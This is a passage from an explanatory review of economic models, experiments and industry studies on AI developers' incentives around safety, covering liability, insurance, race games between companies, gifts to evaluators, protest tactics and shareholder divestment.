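A liability of 167 deters only a company with enough to lose. A company with assets of 60 loses 60 in a disaster, goes bankrupt and leaves the rest of the damages unpaid. It expects to earn 9 − 6 = 3 from the release, so it goes ahead. In this example, a company holds back only if it has at least 90 to lose. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay its likely damages judgment-proof, and even the largest companies are judgment-proof against a large enough catastrophe. A trillion dollars shared among a hundred million victims is $10,000 each, and a developer's shares would probably be worth very little by the time the victims could collect.

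Mandatory insurance can make a company bear the expected cost of an accident before one happens. Suppose the law forbids a release without cover for 167. An insurer who knows that the risk is 10% has to charge at least 16.7, which is more than the 9 the company expects to earn, so there is no release. If safety work cut the risk to 2%, the premium would fall to 3.3 and the company could expect to keep about 6.5, so it would pay up to that much for the work.

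Besides setting a price, insurers can monitor the company, refuse cover, insist on particular safety practices, leave part of each loss with the company, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). But insurance can create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay. Sceptics whom Trout cites have found insurers that underpriced risk to win market share, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information.

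Trout doesn't expect the ordinary market to solve this. He proposes a law that would make a few major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. Each member would help pay for the others' disasters, so each would have a reason to find out how careful the others were. An insurer owned by a single developer would not satisfy the law. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

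Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base a premium on, so the 10% in the example would be a guess. They would also never have to pay a claim for human extinction, so a purely profit-seeking insurer would charge nothing to cover it. Insurance would reduce the risk of extinction only if the precautions that insurers demand against smaller disasters also worked against it.

### Adding a rival

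Suppose two companies can each release their next model early or wait and make it safer. If both wait, each earns 50. If both release early, each earns 35. If only one releases early, it earns 55 and the one that waited earns 30. The company that releases early alone has a first-mover advantage, the extra profit or market share from releasing a product first.

| What one company does | It earns, if its rival waits | It earns, if its rival releases early |
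| --- | --- | --- |
| Waits | 50 | 30 |
| Releases early | 55 | 35 |
| Releases early and pays a penalty of 6 | 49 | 29 |

A company earns 5 more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release early and earn 35 each, although each would earn 50 if both waited. A penalty of 6 for early release makes waiting better by 1 whatever the rival does, so both companies wait and neither pays the penalty.

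Campaigners usually can't impose a penalty on every company. Suppose they can reach only the company whose staff and customers care most about safety. That company waits while its rival releases early, so its earnings fall from 35 to 30 and the rival's rise from 35 to 55. This illustrates Scott Alexander's argument against shaming the most responsive developers. Whether the campaign still reduces the risk of disaster depends on how similar the models are. If each early release carries a separate 10% chance of disaster, the combined risk falls from 19% to 10%. If the two models share the same hidden flaw, one release is enough to expose it, and the risk stays at 10%.

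Pressuring only one company also changes who wants a law. Before the campaign, a rule making both companies wait would have raised each company's earnings by 15. Afterwards, the company under pressure would gain 20 from the rule, but its rival would lose 5 and so have a reason to oppose it. Campaigners who start with the most responsive developer may therefore win its support for a law but turn its rival against one.

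### A catastrophe that both companies would suffer

So far the companies have cared only about market share, but a large enough catastrophe would ruin them both. Suppose each company would lose 1,000 in such a catastrophe, and an early release has a 10% chance of causing one. If both release early, the risk stays at 10% because their models share the same flaws. Each company's expected payoff therefore falls by 100 in every outcome where one or both release early.

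| What one company does | Its result, if its rival waits | Its result, if its rival releases early |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waits | 50 | −70 |
| Releases early | −45 | −65 |
| Releases early and pays a penalty of 6 | −51 | −71 |

A company that expects its rival to release early does better by releasing early too, because it faces the same danger either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a general version of this result. Each player faces the same catastrophic loss whether or not it races, so the loss cancels out of the decision, and making it larger does not deter anyone from racing.

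*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. It found that when there are fewer companies than a critical number, each can expect to profit from reaching AGI. Above that number, they all race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained why in an article from UChicago Harris (2026): "Because other firms are racing." A company that stayed out would still suffer any catastrophe AGI caused, so it may as well try to win. This would explain how a chief executive can sincerely fear AI and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it.

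If the rival is going to wait, however, the better choice is reversed in the second table. Waiting brings 50 and releasing early brings −45. The outcome is stable if both companies race or if both wait, so each company's choice depends on what it expects from the other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same pattern in a model where two companies keep advancing their technology until they decide to stop for good. When the danger is small compared with the profit from going further, a company carries on whatever its rival does. When the danger is large, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. The paper quotes an exchange from Davos in January 2026 that closely resembles the second case. Asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei said he would prefer it too.

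In this second game, pressuring one company can be enough to make both wait. The penalty of 6 makes that company wait whatever its rival does. A rival that knows this expects 50 if it waits and −45 if it doesn't, so it waits too, even though no campaigner has pressured it. Alexander's argument fails here because the less responsive company fears the catastrophe. With 1,000 at stake, that company will wait only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 0.5% and trusts the first company to keep waiting. Public evidence that a model is dangerous might therefore slow a company that doesn't care about its reputation.

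### How far rivals follow

In the two tables, a company can only go at full speed or wait. In richer models, when one company slows down, its rivals usually slow down somewhat too. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if one company can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should also slow down, and all of them may end up better off. The commitment has to be credible because rivals would have no reason to slow down if the company could quietly speed up again next month.

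Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify this with a model in which three developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all three. Otherwise, they compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's odds. Going slower usually helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time, so people know more about controlling each new level of capability when it arrives.

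A developer accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger to justify the cost. If the three acted as one, the only cost would be waiting longer for their profits, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A month would then be worth waiting for if it cut the total danger by as little as 0.25%. For a developer in a race, the requirement is much higher:

**number of developers × cost of waiting + pull of the prize = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%**

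Each developer bears the full loss from its own delay but counts only a third of the danger that the delay removes, so the loss weighs three times as much against the danger as it would for the three together. The prize is a far stronger incentive. Each developer could gain a lot by taking customers from the other two, but the three together would gain nothing, since one of them will win the prize anyway.

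| Who slows down | Research by the others (share of computing power) | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 50% | 75% |
| One developer, to 10% research | 46% | 68% |
| One developer, almost to zero | 35% | 57% |
| All three, to 10% research | 10% | 52% |
| All three, almost to zero | almost zero | 6% |

One developer that nearly stops its capability research achieves 27% of the reduction that a rule for all three would. Gan stresses how little that is, though a fall from 75% to 57% could also be seen as an extraordinary achievement for a single company. But the company would have to give up almost everything that makes it a frontier developer. A more realistic cut in capability research, to 10%, produces a fall of seven percentage points.

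The rivals in this table slow down, but that depends on the size of the prize. When one of three developers slows down slightly, the other two also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a developer's value, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so the other two don't respond to a small slowdown. With only two developers, the other one always slows down a little.

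As Gan says, none of these percentages is an estimate of the real danger. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. Because Gan chose the strength of the competition for the prize so that racing developers would put half their computing power into research, the model also can't show that this competition is what drives real developers.

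Gan's other result bears on what campaigners ask for. If every developer raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The fall would be larger, but the developers respond to the lower danger by going faster, raising research from 50% to 75% of their computing power. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised internal controls and outside audits in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model the race goes on as before. The size of the effect is doubtful, because developers in the model lose nothing when they take computing power away from customers, while real ones would lose revenue. Still, it is plausible that a company that feels safer may speed up, offsetting some of the safety gain.

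### Numbers, enmity and imitation

Many of these models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which was published when no company was close to building powerful AI. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the chance that things go well.

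How much safety the teams give up in the model depends partly on enmity, which measures how bad it would be for one team if another succeeded. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If enmity is 1, ability can vary by as much as safety can, and nobody knows how able any team is, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

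Enmity matters for the argument that a careful company should race so that a worse one does not win. A team has little reason to cut corners if it would be content to see a careful rival succeed, but much more if it believes, even sincerely, that only it can be trusted with AI. But the teams in Armstrong's model differ only in ability, so the model can't be used to judge whether it is right to race against a rival that really is more reckless.

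Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also found that dividing an industry's resources among more companies shifts them from safety to speed. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous if the number of companies is above the critical market size, but below that size some of the extra money goes into safety and the danger falls. Investing in a careful developer might therefore do good in a small field and harm in a crowded one, and helping to found another developer makes the field more crowded. They allow an exception for a cautious newcomer with public backing, which could encourage private companies to be more careful.

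Choi and his co-authors looked instead at how similar the companies' models are. Their two companies can each release now or spend a period testing. Suppose that a safe model earns 1 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 1, and the chance that a model is unsafe is 55%. A company that releases now expects to lose 0.10 if it releases alone, or 0.05 if its rival releases too, because they then share the market and the damage. Testing would reveal whether a model is safe, so on these numbers both companies should wait.

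The temptation to go first comes from the first-mover advantage. Suppose the company that goes first later keeps 80% of the market instead of half. Going first is then worth an extra 0.3, but only if both models turn out to be safe, because otherwise the companies don't compete for the market.

- If the models have the same flaws, both are safe 45% of the time. Going first is worth 0.135, more than the loss of 0.10, and both companies release untested models.
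- If their flaws are unrelated, both are safe only 20% of the time, and going first is worth 0.06. That is too little to justify releasing alone but enough to justify following a rival. Both may wait, or both may release for fear of missing out.
- If the flaws are unrelated and the first company keeps only 70% of the market, going first is worth 0.04, and both wait.

Frontier models are probably closer to the first case, since most of them rely on similar methods. Similarity can also have the opposite effect when tests are poor, because each company would rather let the other release first and learn from what happens. The two may then release less than would maximise their joint profit, which is wasteful for an ordinary product. But when the possible harm is very large and the two periods matter about equally, it is better for society if both companies wait, so their reluctance does no damage.

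Choi and his co-authors recommend public support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these weaken the first-mover advantage. Gan goes further, arguing that if every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the three developers in his model would all slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. He admits that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals. Open models also make it easier for new companies to join the race, and Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors would prefer fewer companies in it. The economic models lead to different conclusions because each leaves out a problem that another includes, and none shows which problem is bigger.

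### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong's model, the disclosure that outside groups often ask of AI companies can increase risk. When the two teams in the example above learn how capable they are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Teams that know they are weak take more risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh mostly found the reverse in *Racing to Ruin*. If each company sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If the news travels slowly enough, stopping first achieves nothing, and both may carry on until disaster is certain. The one exception is when companies only half trust each other. Quicker news can then make things worse at first, because each company loses little by waiting for the other to stop before it does.

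These results concern different kinds of information. A company learns from a public ranking of models how close its rival is, and that knowledge made the teams in Armstrong's model reckless. An inspector can confirm that a rival has halted a training run, which lets the company respond to what the rival is doing. Outside groups therefore have more reason to ask for inspectors than for rankings.

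*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives another reason to look inside companies. In its model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger arises only when the more advanced company gets ahead of the safety research. The companies race if the danger is low and keep to a safe pace without government enforcement if it is high. In between, either can happen. But if a company can develop an AI system in secret before releasing it, it can build a lead before its rival notices, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

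In the same model, faster safety research makes restraint more attractive, because a company that pauses can safely move again sooner. A grant for safety research could therefore help slow the race as well as make AI models safer, even if the donor has no leverage over any company. This may not be enough, since in one version of the model, racing remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as the companies can.

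### Everyday errors

Competition does not always work against safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The chatbot sometimes gives legal advice it is not qualified to give, which harms the agency. Each agency can pay to train the model further and make such errors rarer.

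An agency with fewer errors has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from the others. Competition therefore pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would be best for their joint profits. The supplier may invest too little, because a safer AI model benefits every agency but the supplier collects only part of that benefit in the fees it negotiates. A legal minimum standard raises safety in this economic model, though a very strict one lowers profits and might drive the supplier out of the market.

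Tsoy says his model concerns lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks, and the incentives differ between the two. When a chatbot misleads a customer, the agency that uses it bears the loss and its competitors gain. After a catastrophe, the company that caused it bears only a small part of the harm, and its competitors may be ruined too. Trout argues that market forces already punish companies for small accidents involving their own customers, so insurers have less to add there than for disasters that harm everyone else. A developer whose customers demand fewer mistakes may become very good at preventing them, but outsiders could infer little from this about its efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

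### Founders, staff, states and missing numbers

In most of these models, the companies agree about how dangerous AI is, but real founders disagree. In the game with a shared catastrophe, a rival follows a cautious company only if the rival puts the risk above 0.5%, so a single chief executive who thinks the danger is imaginary can keep everyone racing. If several companies make honest errors in judging the same risk, the one that underestimates it most is likely to move first. Founders may also care about more than profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies took account of the losses a disaster would inflict on everyone else, and some founders say they do.

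These models don't include employees' preferences either. If engineers would accept lower pay to work for a careful company, waiting could save the company more than the 5 it would earn from an early release in the first game, and no campaign would be needed. If the most ambitious engineers left for whichever company was moving fastest, waiting would cost more. The models also omit shareholders who would accept lower returns for less harm, though economists have modelled such investors for other industries.

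These models mostly treat governments as makers of rules that companies obey, but governments also buy AI, subsidise it and worry about falling behind one another. A law that bound every American developer would restrain them all equally, but it would restrain only one side in the race with China. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their models may also apply to that race, with countries in place of companies, but no court could enforce a penalty against a country as it could against a company.

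The models' main weakness is their lack of measurements. Most of the results depend on the first-mover advantage, yet none of these papers measures how many customers a developer gains by releasing a model three months early, or how many it keeps when a rival catches up. They also don't use data on what companies actually spend on safety. In the first game, releasing early brings only 5 more than waiting, so a penalty of 6 is enough to deter it. If the real advantage were 50, the same campaign would not deter early release.

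## Experiments on gifts, good works and protest

Experiments can test some of the economic models' assumptions about behaviour under competition, as well as other claims about influence, such as whether a gift makes the recipient favour the giver. The participants are usually students or online workers playing for small sums, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI companies.

### A race for two pounds

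In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a technology race online in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

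A winner who had taken risks could lose everything. Players who had chosen unsafe development every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group. Those who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

The researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but both groups chose unsafe development 56% of the time. A 10% group that the researchers added later chose it 64% of the time. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either.

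The rules may explain part of this. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe move wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% group, that move carries only a 10% risk of losing the prize. A frontier developer could be in a similar position if skipping one set of tests is enough to get ahead.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times higher if the rival had just done so. A player with a 45% chance of choosing it after the rival's safe move would have a 66% chance after an unsafe one. This pattern fits models in which a company's choice depends on what it expects from its competitor, and suggests that slowing one developer might slow another. But Fernández Domingos and Han reported it only after their predictions had failed, and it was weaker in the analysis they had planned beforehand.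 They also didn't control the rivals' moves, so they can't be sure that one player's choice caused the other's.

The claim in their title is shakier. Players who had fallen behind took more risks when both sides had just played safe. In a simpler analysis that ignored such combinations, it was the players who were ahead who took slightly more risks, though the difference could easily be chance. The game also leaves out catastrophe in the sense that matters here, because a setback hurts only the winner. (The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, helped to fund the study.)

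### A gift at someone else's expense

Safety groups that take money from AI developers or their founders may also judge those companies on the public's behalf. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017) studied a simple version of this problem with students in Munich. One student, the decision maker, received a fixed wage of 20 tokens to choose between two products for another student, the client. Two more students played the producers, and the one whose product the decision maker chose earned 16 tokens. The products were lotteries that paid the client, so everyone could see roughly how good each one was.

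Before anyone knew what the products were, one of the producers could give up a token so that the decision maker received two. She therefore learned nothing about the products from the gift, and she kept it whichever one she chose. She met new partners in each of 20 rounds, and neither the producers nor the client learned which product she had picked, so she had no future favours to hope for.

Gifts still swayed decision makers in Malmendier and Schmidt's 2012 version, which had 356 participants. They chose the producer's product 34% of the time when gifts were impossible and 68% of the time after a gift. Almost half chose it after a gift even when it was worth six tokens less to the client on average, compared with fewer than one in ten without gifts. When the producer could have given a gift but kept the token, they chose its product only 21% of the time. An evaluator might therefore be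 too kind to a company that funds it and too harsh if the company stops.

The published experiments had 740 participants and tested several remedies. The table shows Malmendier and Schmidt's estimates of how much more often decision makers chose the giver's product than they did when gifts were impossible.

| Conditions | Increase after a gift (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Client doesn't learn of the gift or the choice | 29 |
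| Client learns of both | 22 |
| Client learns of both and can punish the decision maker | 21 |
| Gift is three times as large | 16 |
| Client gives the decision maker a share of the profits | 25 |
| Client could share the profits but doesn't | 39 |
| There is no client, and the decision maker chooses for herself | 19 |

Disclosure seems to have helped a little at most, since the fall from 29 to 22 points could be due to chance. Disclosing grants may still help readers allow for bias, but it probably won't make a safety report itself much fairer.

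Limits on the size of gifts have even less support. *You owe me* (2017), a summary by the American Economic Association, reports that smaller gifts had more influence. The statistical evidence for that is weak, but nothing in the data suggests that larger gifts worked better. Smaller gifts may have more influence because people expect a large gift and feel less grateful for it, or because a large gift makes the giver's motive too obvious.

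Decision makers who chose for themselves ignored the gift when the giver's product was much worse, and those with a share of the client's profits did much the same. So an evaluator who would suffer for missing a dangerous flaw, perhaps through lost reputation or legal liability, should be harder to sway than one who gets the same fee either way. But this remedy can backfire, because decision makers favoured the giver most when the client could have offered them a share and hadn't.

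Malmendier and Schmidt paid decision makers for accurate estimates of how often they had chosen what the client wanted. Their estimates were close, though they thought others were more easily influenced than they were. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who relies on people's accounts of how money affects them, but the estimates were anonymous and nobody's career depended on them.

A gift can also make people less likely to do what the giver wants. In *When the context backfires* (Arráiz, Bhanot and Calero, 2020), bank officers in Ecuador invited 793 owners of very small businesses to a training programme and gave some of them expensive chocolate with the invitation. The chocolate reduced participation by 8.3 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the Munich result, because the owners weren't deciding on anyone else's behalf.

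These experiments are much closer to a supplier giving someone a bottle of wine than to a donor giving a research grant. A grant can pay salaries for years, and the recipient usually hopes for another. The Munich experiment deliberately removed that hope, so it didn't measure the fear of losing funds, which could add to the effect of gratitude. On the other hand, professional evaluators have written methods and colleagues who check their work. Observational studies of doctors and drug companies are a better guide to how professionals behave, although they can't separate gratitude from self-interest as clearly. Schmidt asks his students not to send him presents and thinks some fields should abolish gifts.

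### Good works, staff and shareholders

Some critics worry that a company's good deeds will make its staff less careful. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, as if the good deed had earned permission. To test whether an employer's good works can have this effect on its workers, John List and Fatemeh Momeni set up a firm for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* and hired more than 1,500 people, some of whom learned of the firm's good works. Learning of them increased the number of workers who shirked their main duties by 24%, so if 20 in 100 would have shirked otherwise, about 25 did.

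Other evidence points in the opposite direction. Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, began by surveying full-time American workers. Those who saw their employer as doing good said they were less willing to lie to it, and they seemed to feel worse about cheating a decent employer. The survey results may differ from those of List and Momeni's experiment because the settings were different, or because people don't always behave as they say they would.

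Shirking is very different from building unsafe AI, because a worker who shirks harms the employer, while an engineer who skips a safety test may help the employer release a model sooner. The closest parallel at a frontier developer would be an engineer who objects less to a rushed release because they feel that joining the careful company already contributed to safety. No participant in these experiments faced a choice like that.

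The evidence that good works help with hiring is more directly relevant. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, economists created a firm, advertised jobs to more than 1,100 people and described the work to some of them as socially oriented. That description attracted more productive employees. This supports the critics' worry that a visible safety team helps an AI company recruit. That may be good if the recruits work on safety, but the same reputation also attracts people who will make the next model more powerful.

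Shareholders may reward good works too. In *The Moral Preferences of Investors*, Jean-François Bonnefon and his co-authors auctioned shares in companies that gave money to charity or took money away from it. Participants paid more for the generous companies and less for the harmful ones, roughly in proportion to the amount given or taken. But they paid just as much when the company would have made the donation whether or not they bought the share. They seemed to want to own a good company, but to care little whether their investment led it to do more good.

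In *Do Investors Care about Impact?* (2023), Florian Heeb and his co-authors offered experienced private investors a choice between an ordinary investment and one that reduced carbon emissions. The investors would give up a substantial amount of money for the greener investment, but not significantly more when it saved ten times as much carbon. They paid more for investments that saved more carbon only when they saw several green investments side by side.

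The difference may come from how easy the benefits were to judge. A dollar given to charity is twice as good as 50 cents, but few people know whether half a tonne of carbon is a lot. AI safety is harder to judge than either. If investors treat it as Heeb's participants treated carbon, a developer could get most of the reward for its first visible safety measure and little for expensive later ones, which would encourage safetywashing. Public comparisons between developers might help, although they would reward a company for being safer than its rivals even if all were dangerous.

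These studies also can't show how much a developer's share price would change. The participants decided what a share was worth to them, but on a stock market, investors who care only about profit can buy what other investors sell.

### Radicals and moderates

Scott Alexander feared that a hostile campaign against AI companies would spoil the safety movement's relations with them, but such a campaign could also improve those relations. A radical flank is a faction that uses more extreme tactics or makes more extreme demands than the rest of its movement, and the radical flank effect is its influence on how people see the moderates. The effect is positive if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable by comparison and negative if they discredit everyone in the movement.

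In two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg asked participants to read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and a second faction that was either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the second faction used radical tactics such as destroying property, even though the description of the moderate group stayed the same. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. Participants saw the moderates as less extreme by contrast, so they identified with them more and supported them more.

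Later experiments only partly agreed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues showed invented newspaper articles to 485 people in Britain and 455 in the United States. The British article described a protest over a university's cuts to sustainable catering, and the American one a protest against fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas. In some versions everyone protested peacefully, in others only one faction (the radical flank) turned violent, and in others the whole protest did. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in Britain, but in the United States it instead lowered support for the radicals. Readers who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly.

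Willer and Feinberg also ran six experiments with Chloe Kovacheff on causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. They found that extreme protest made people identify less with the movement, as Stanford Graduate School of Business reported. This seems to contradict their other result, but the two are compatible because the researchers asked about different things. People can turn against a group that blocks a road, and against its movement in general, while warming to a separate group that condemns the blockade. A moderate AI safety group gains from this contrast only if the public can tell it apart from the radical ones, and most people probably couldn't name a group of either kind.

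Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objected that these experiments give every participant the same amount to read. Outside the laboratory, throwing soup at a painting attracts far more coverage than a polite march, so it may win more support in total even if it persuades a smaller share of the people who see it. That works only if the protest wins over more people than it repels. Suppose that a march persuades 2% of 100,000 readers and soup-throwing persuades a net 0.5% of a million. The march gains 2,000 supporters and the soup-throwing gains 5,000. If the soup-throwing repels a net 0.5% instead, the movement loses 5,000 supporters. Attention might still be worth having if it gets a neglected issue onto politicians' agendas, but the experiments measured opinions and did not test this.

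None of these researchers measured whether a company changed its behaviour. Public support for a campaign against an AI company still has to move customers or legislators, who then have to make refusing worse for the company than giving way. If each of the three steps, starting with the protest winning public support, succeeded three times in ten, the campaign would succeed about three times in a hundred.

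### From individuals to companies

In most of these experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people to conditions, such as being offered chocolate or reading about a violent protest, so they can be fairly confident that this caused the difference in behaviour, and in which direction. In Munich, the researchers controlled whether a gift was possible, but the producers chose whether to give it. That probably matters little, because the producers chose before they saw the products and met new decision makers in each round. The race experiment is weaker on this point, because the researchers set only the level of risk, not what the rival did.

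The size of an effect is much harder to carry over to companies. A student who gives up nothing by favouring a producer is a poor guide to a company that could lose billions by delaying a model. A company's decisions also involve engineers, lawyers and directors, who may correct one another's biases or share them. Researchers can't experiment on the companies themselves, because there are too few frontier developers to randomly assign some to face a protest and others not.

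Experiments could come closer to the case of AI developers than the one with Munich students and lotteries. An experimenter could send the same safety report to professional evaluators, tell half of them that the developer had funded their institute, and compare the two groups' verdicts. That would measure bias in the people whose judgement matters, but not how the company would respond to a bad verdict.

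## Statistical studies from other industries

Oil companies, food chains and drug makers have faced pressure from investors, customers and campaigners for decades, so researchers can study how hundreds of them responded and what became of the scientists and charities that took such companies' money. But the researchers didn't choose who came under pressure or who received a grant. Campaigners prefer targets that look likely to give in, and companies prefer to fund people who already agree with them, so a strong correlation may reflect how the targets and recipients were chosen more than any effect of the pressure or money.

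### Selling shares or voting them

A shareholder who dislikes what a company does can either sell the shares or keep them and vote. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares these choices in a mathematical model. In the model, a dirty company harms the world and can stop by paying for cleaner technology. The harm to any one investor is negligible, so a purely selfish investor ignores it. Other investors care about the welfare of strangers, though perhaps very little.

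They illustrate voting with a real decision. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have spent about $19 million on burning a toxic substance called PFOA. It polluted the Ohio River instead, at a cost to society of about $350 million. The Bronfman family owned roughly 20% of DuPont, so burning the waste would have cost them $3.8 million. They would have voted for it only if they valued a dollar to other people at more than about one cent to themselves. An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost 19 cents, in return for a gain to society of $331 million. Almost anyone would accept that. (The vote is hypothetical, and Broccardo and her co-authors have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.)

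If most shareholders are small and care even slightly about others, a vote produces the clean outcome whenever the harm exceeds the cost of preventing it. The result also binds the selfish minority, who must pay their share. A large owner can be worse for the public than many small ones, because the large owner bears more of the cost of preventing harm. AI founders with most of their wealth in one company are in the Bronfmans' position, though a pledge to give most of it away reduces their private loss.

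Selling is weaker because other investors buy the shares. In the model:

**fall in share price = fraction of investors who divest × cost of cleaning up**

Suppose that cleaning up costs $10 a share and that a fifth of investors refuse to hold dirty companies. The dirty companies' share price falls by only $2. Some companies clean up to attract the investors who divested. With one choice of numbers, divestment by 20% of investors leads 12% of companies to clean up. That figure drops to 4% and eventually to zero as the remaining investors become more willing to swap one company's shares for another's.

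Investors who divest also give up some profit, because dirty companies are more profitable. If every company faced DuPont's choice, nobody in the model would divest unless some investors were willing to give up 19 cents so that others would gain about $4.70. By voting, they would give up the same 19 cents for a gain of $331 million. The calculation for consumer boycotts is almost the same as for divestment, because other customers buy what the boycotters don't.

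If most of the votes belong to people who don't care about the harm, voting achieves nothing, while divestment may achieve a little. When founders control the vote, outside shareholders depend on what the founders want. Broccardo and her co-authors expect this problem, since founders who foresee pressure from shareholders have a reason to write unequal voting rights into the company's rules. But founders' control can also protect safety. A selfish bidder could buy a clean company cheaply from scattered shareholders and make it dirty again, but founders who hold most of the votes can refuse the bid.

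The model fits AI best in its treatment of workers. If some refuse to work for dirty companies, those companies have to pay more for staff, especially when skilled people are hard to replace. Broccardo and colleagues argue that workers can force a dominant employer to go clean, at no cost to themselves, if enough of them refuse to work for it. Frontier AI has few employers and few people who can train the best models. Researchers who would work only for a careful developer could therefore have far more leverage than shareholders who would invest only in a careful developer, at least until AI can do the researchers' jobs.

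The model assumes that everybody knows how large the harm is, but AI companies' shareholders disagree about whether there is any danger. A generous investor who thinks the risk is imaginary will vote against paying to reduce it. The model also assumes that people's values are fixed. As Broccardo and her co-authors concede, exit changes minds better than voting does, because newspapers can report every prominent departure but find little to report in a shareholder vote.

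### What divestment costs a company

Selling a company's shares on the stock market takes no money from the company. It hurts the company only by raising its cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors when it needs new money. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) calculated this effect for American companies from the share of stock market wealth that socially conscious investors hold (less than 2%), the share of companies those investors avoid (about a quarter), and how closely the returns on those companies follow the rest of the market.

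Returns on divested stocks follow the rest of the market very closely, so other investors need little encouragement to buy them. Divestment raised the companies' cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point, which is an extra $440,000 a year for a company that raised $10 billion. A trade group that promotes ethical investing gives a much higher estimate of how much money is invested this way. Berk explained in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies* that even with that estimate, the effect is only 8 basis points, or $8 million a year. Socially conscious investors would need to hold more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

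These figures come from a formula, so Berk and van Binsbergen also checked share prices when companies joined or left the index tracked by the largest social index fund, and found that they hardly moved. Traders may have expected some of these changes, which would hide part of the effect, but an effect large enough to alter a company's plans should still have been visible. An older study of the campaign against apartheid, cited by Broccardo and her co-authors, likewise found that divestment had no impact on the share prices of South African companies.

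A higher cost of capital might even make a company behave worse. Suppose a dirty project earns $10 million every year, while a clean one earns $5 million next year and 5% more each year after that. If investors require a return of 10%, each project is worth $100 million. If they require 12%, the dirty project is worth $83 million and the clean one only $71 million, because most of its earnings come later.

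Hartzmark and Shue (2024), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, studied how companies' greenhouse gas emissions changed with their cost of capital from 2002 to 2020. The dirtiest fifth of companies emitted 261 times as much per dollar of revenue as the cleanest fifth. When the cost of capital rose by one percentage point, the dirtiest companies emitted another 6.2 tons for every $1 million of revenue, while the cleanest companies' emissions barely changed. Dirty companies in financial distress emitted 40 to 75 tons more. Hartzmark and Shue reissued the paper in 2026 with the same conclusion.

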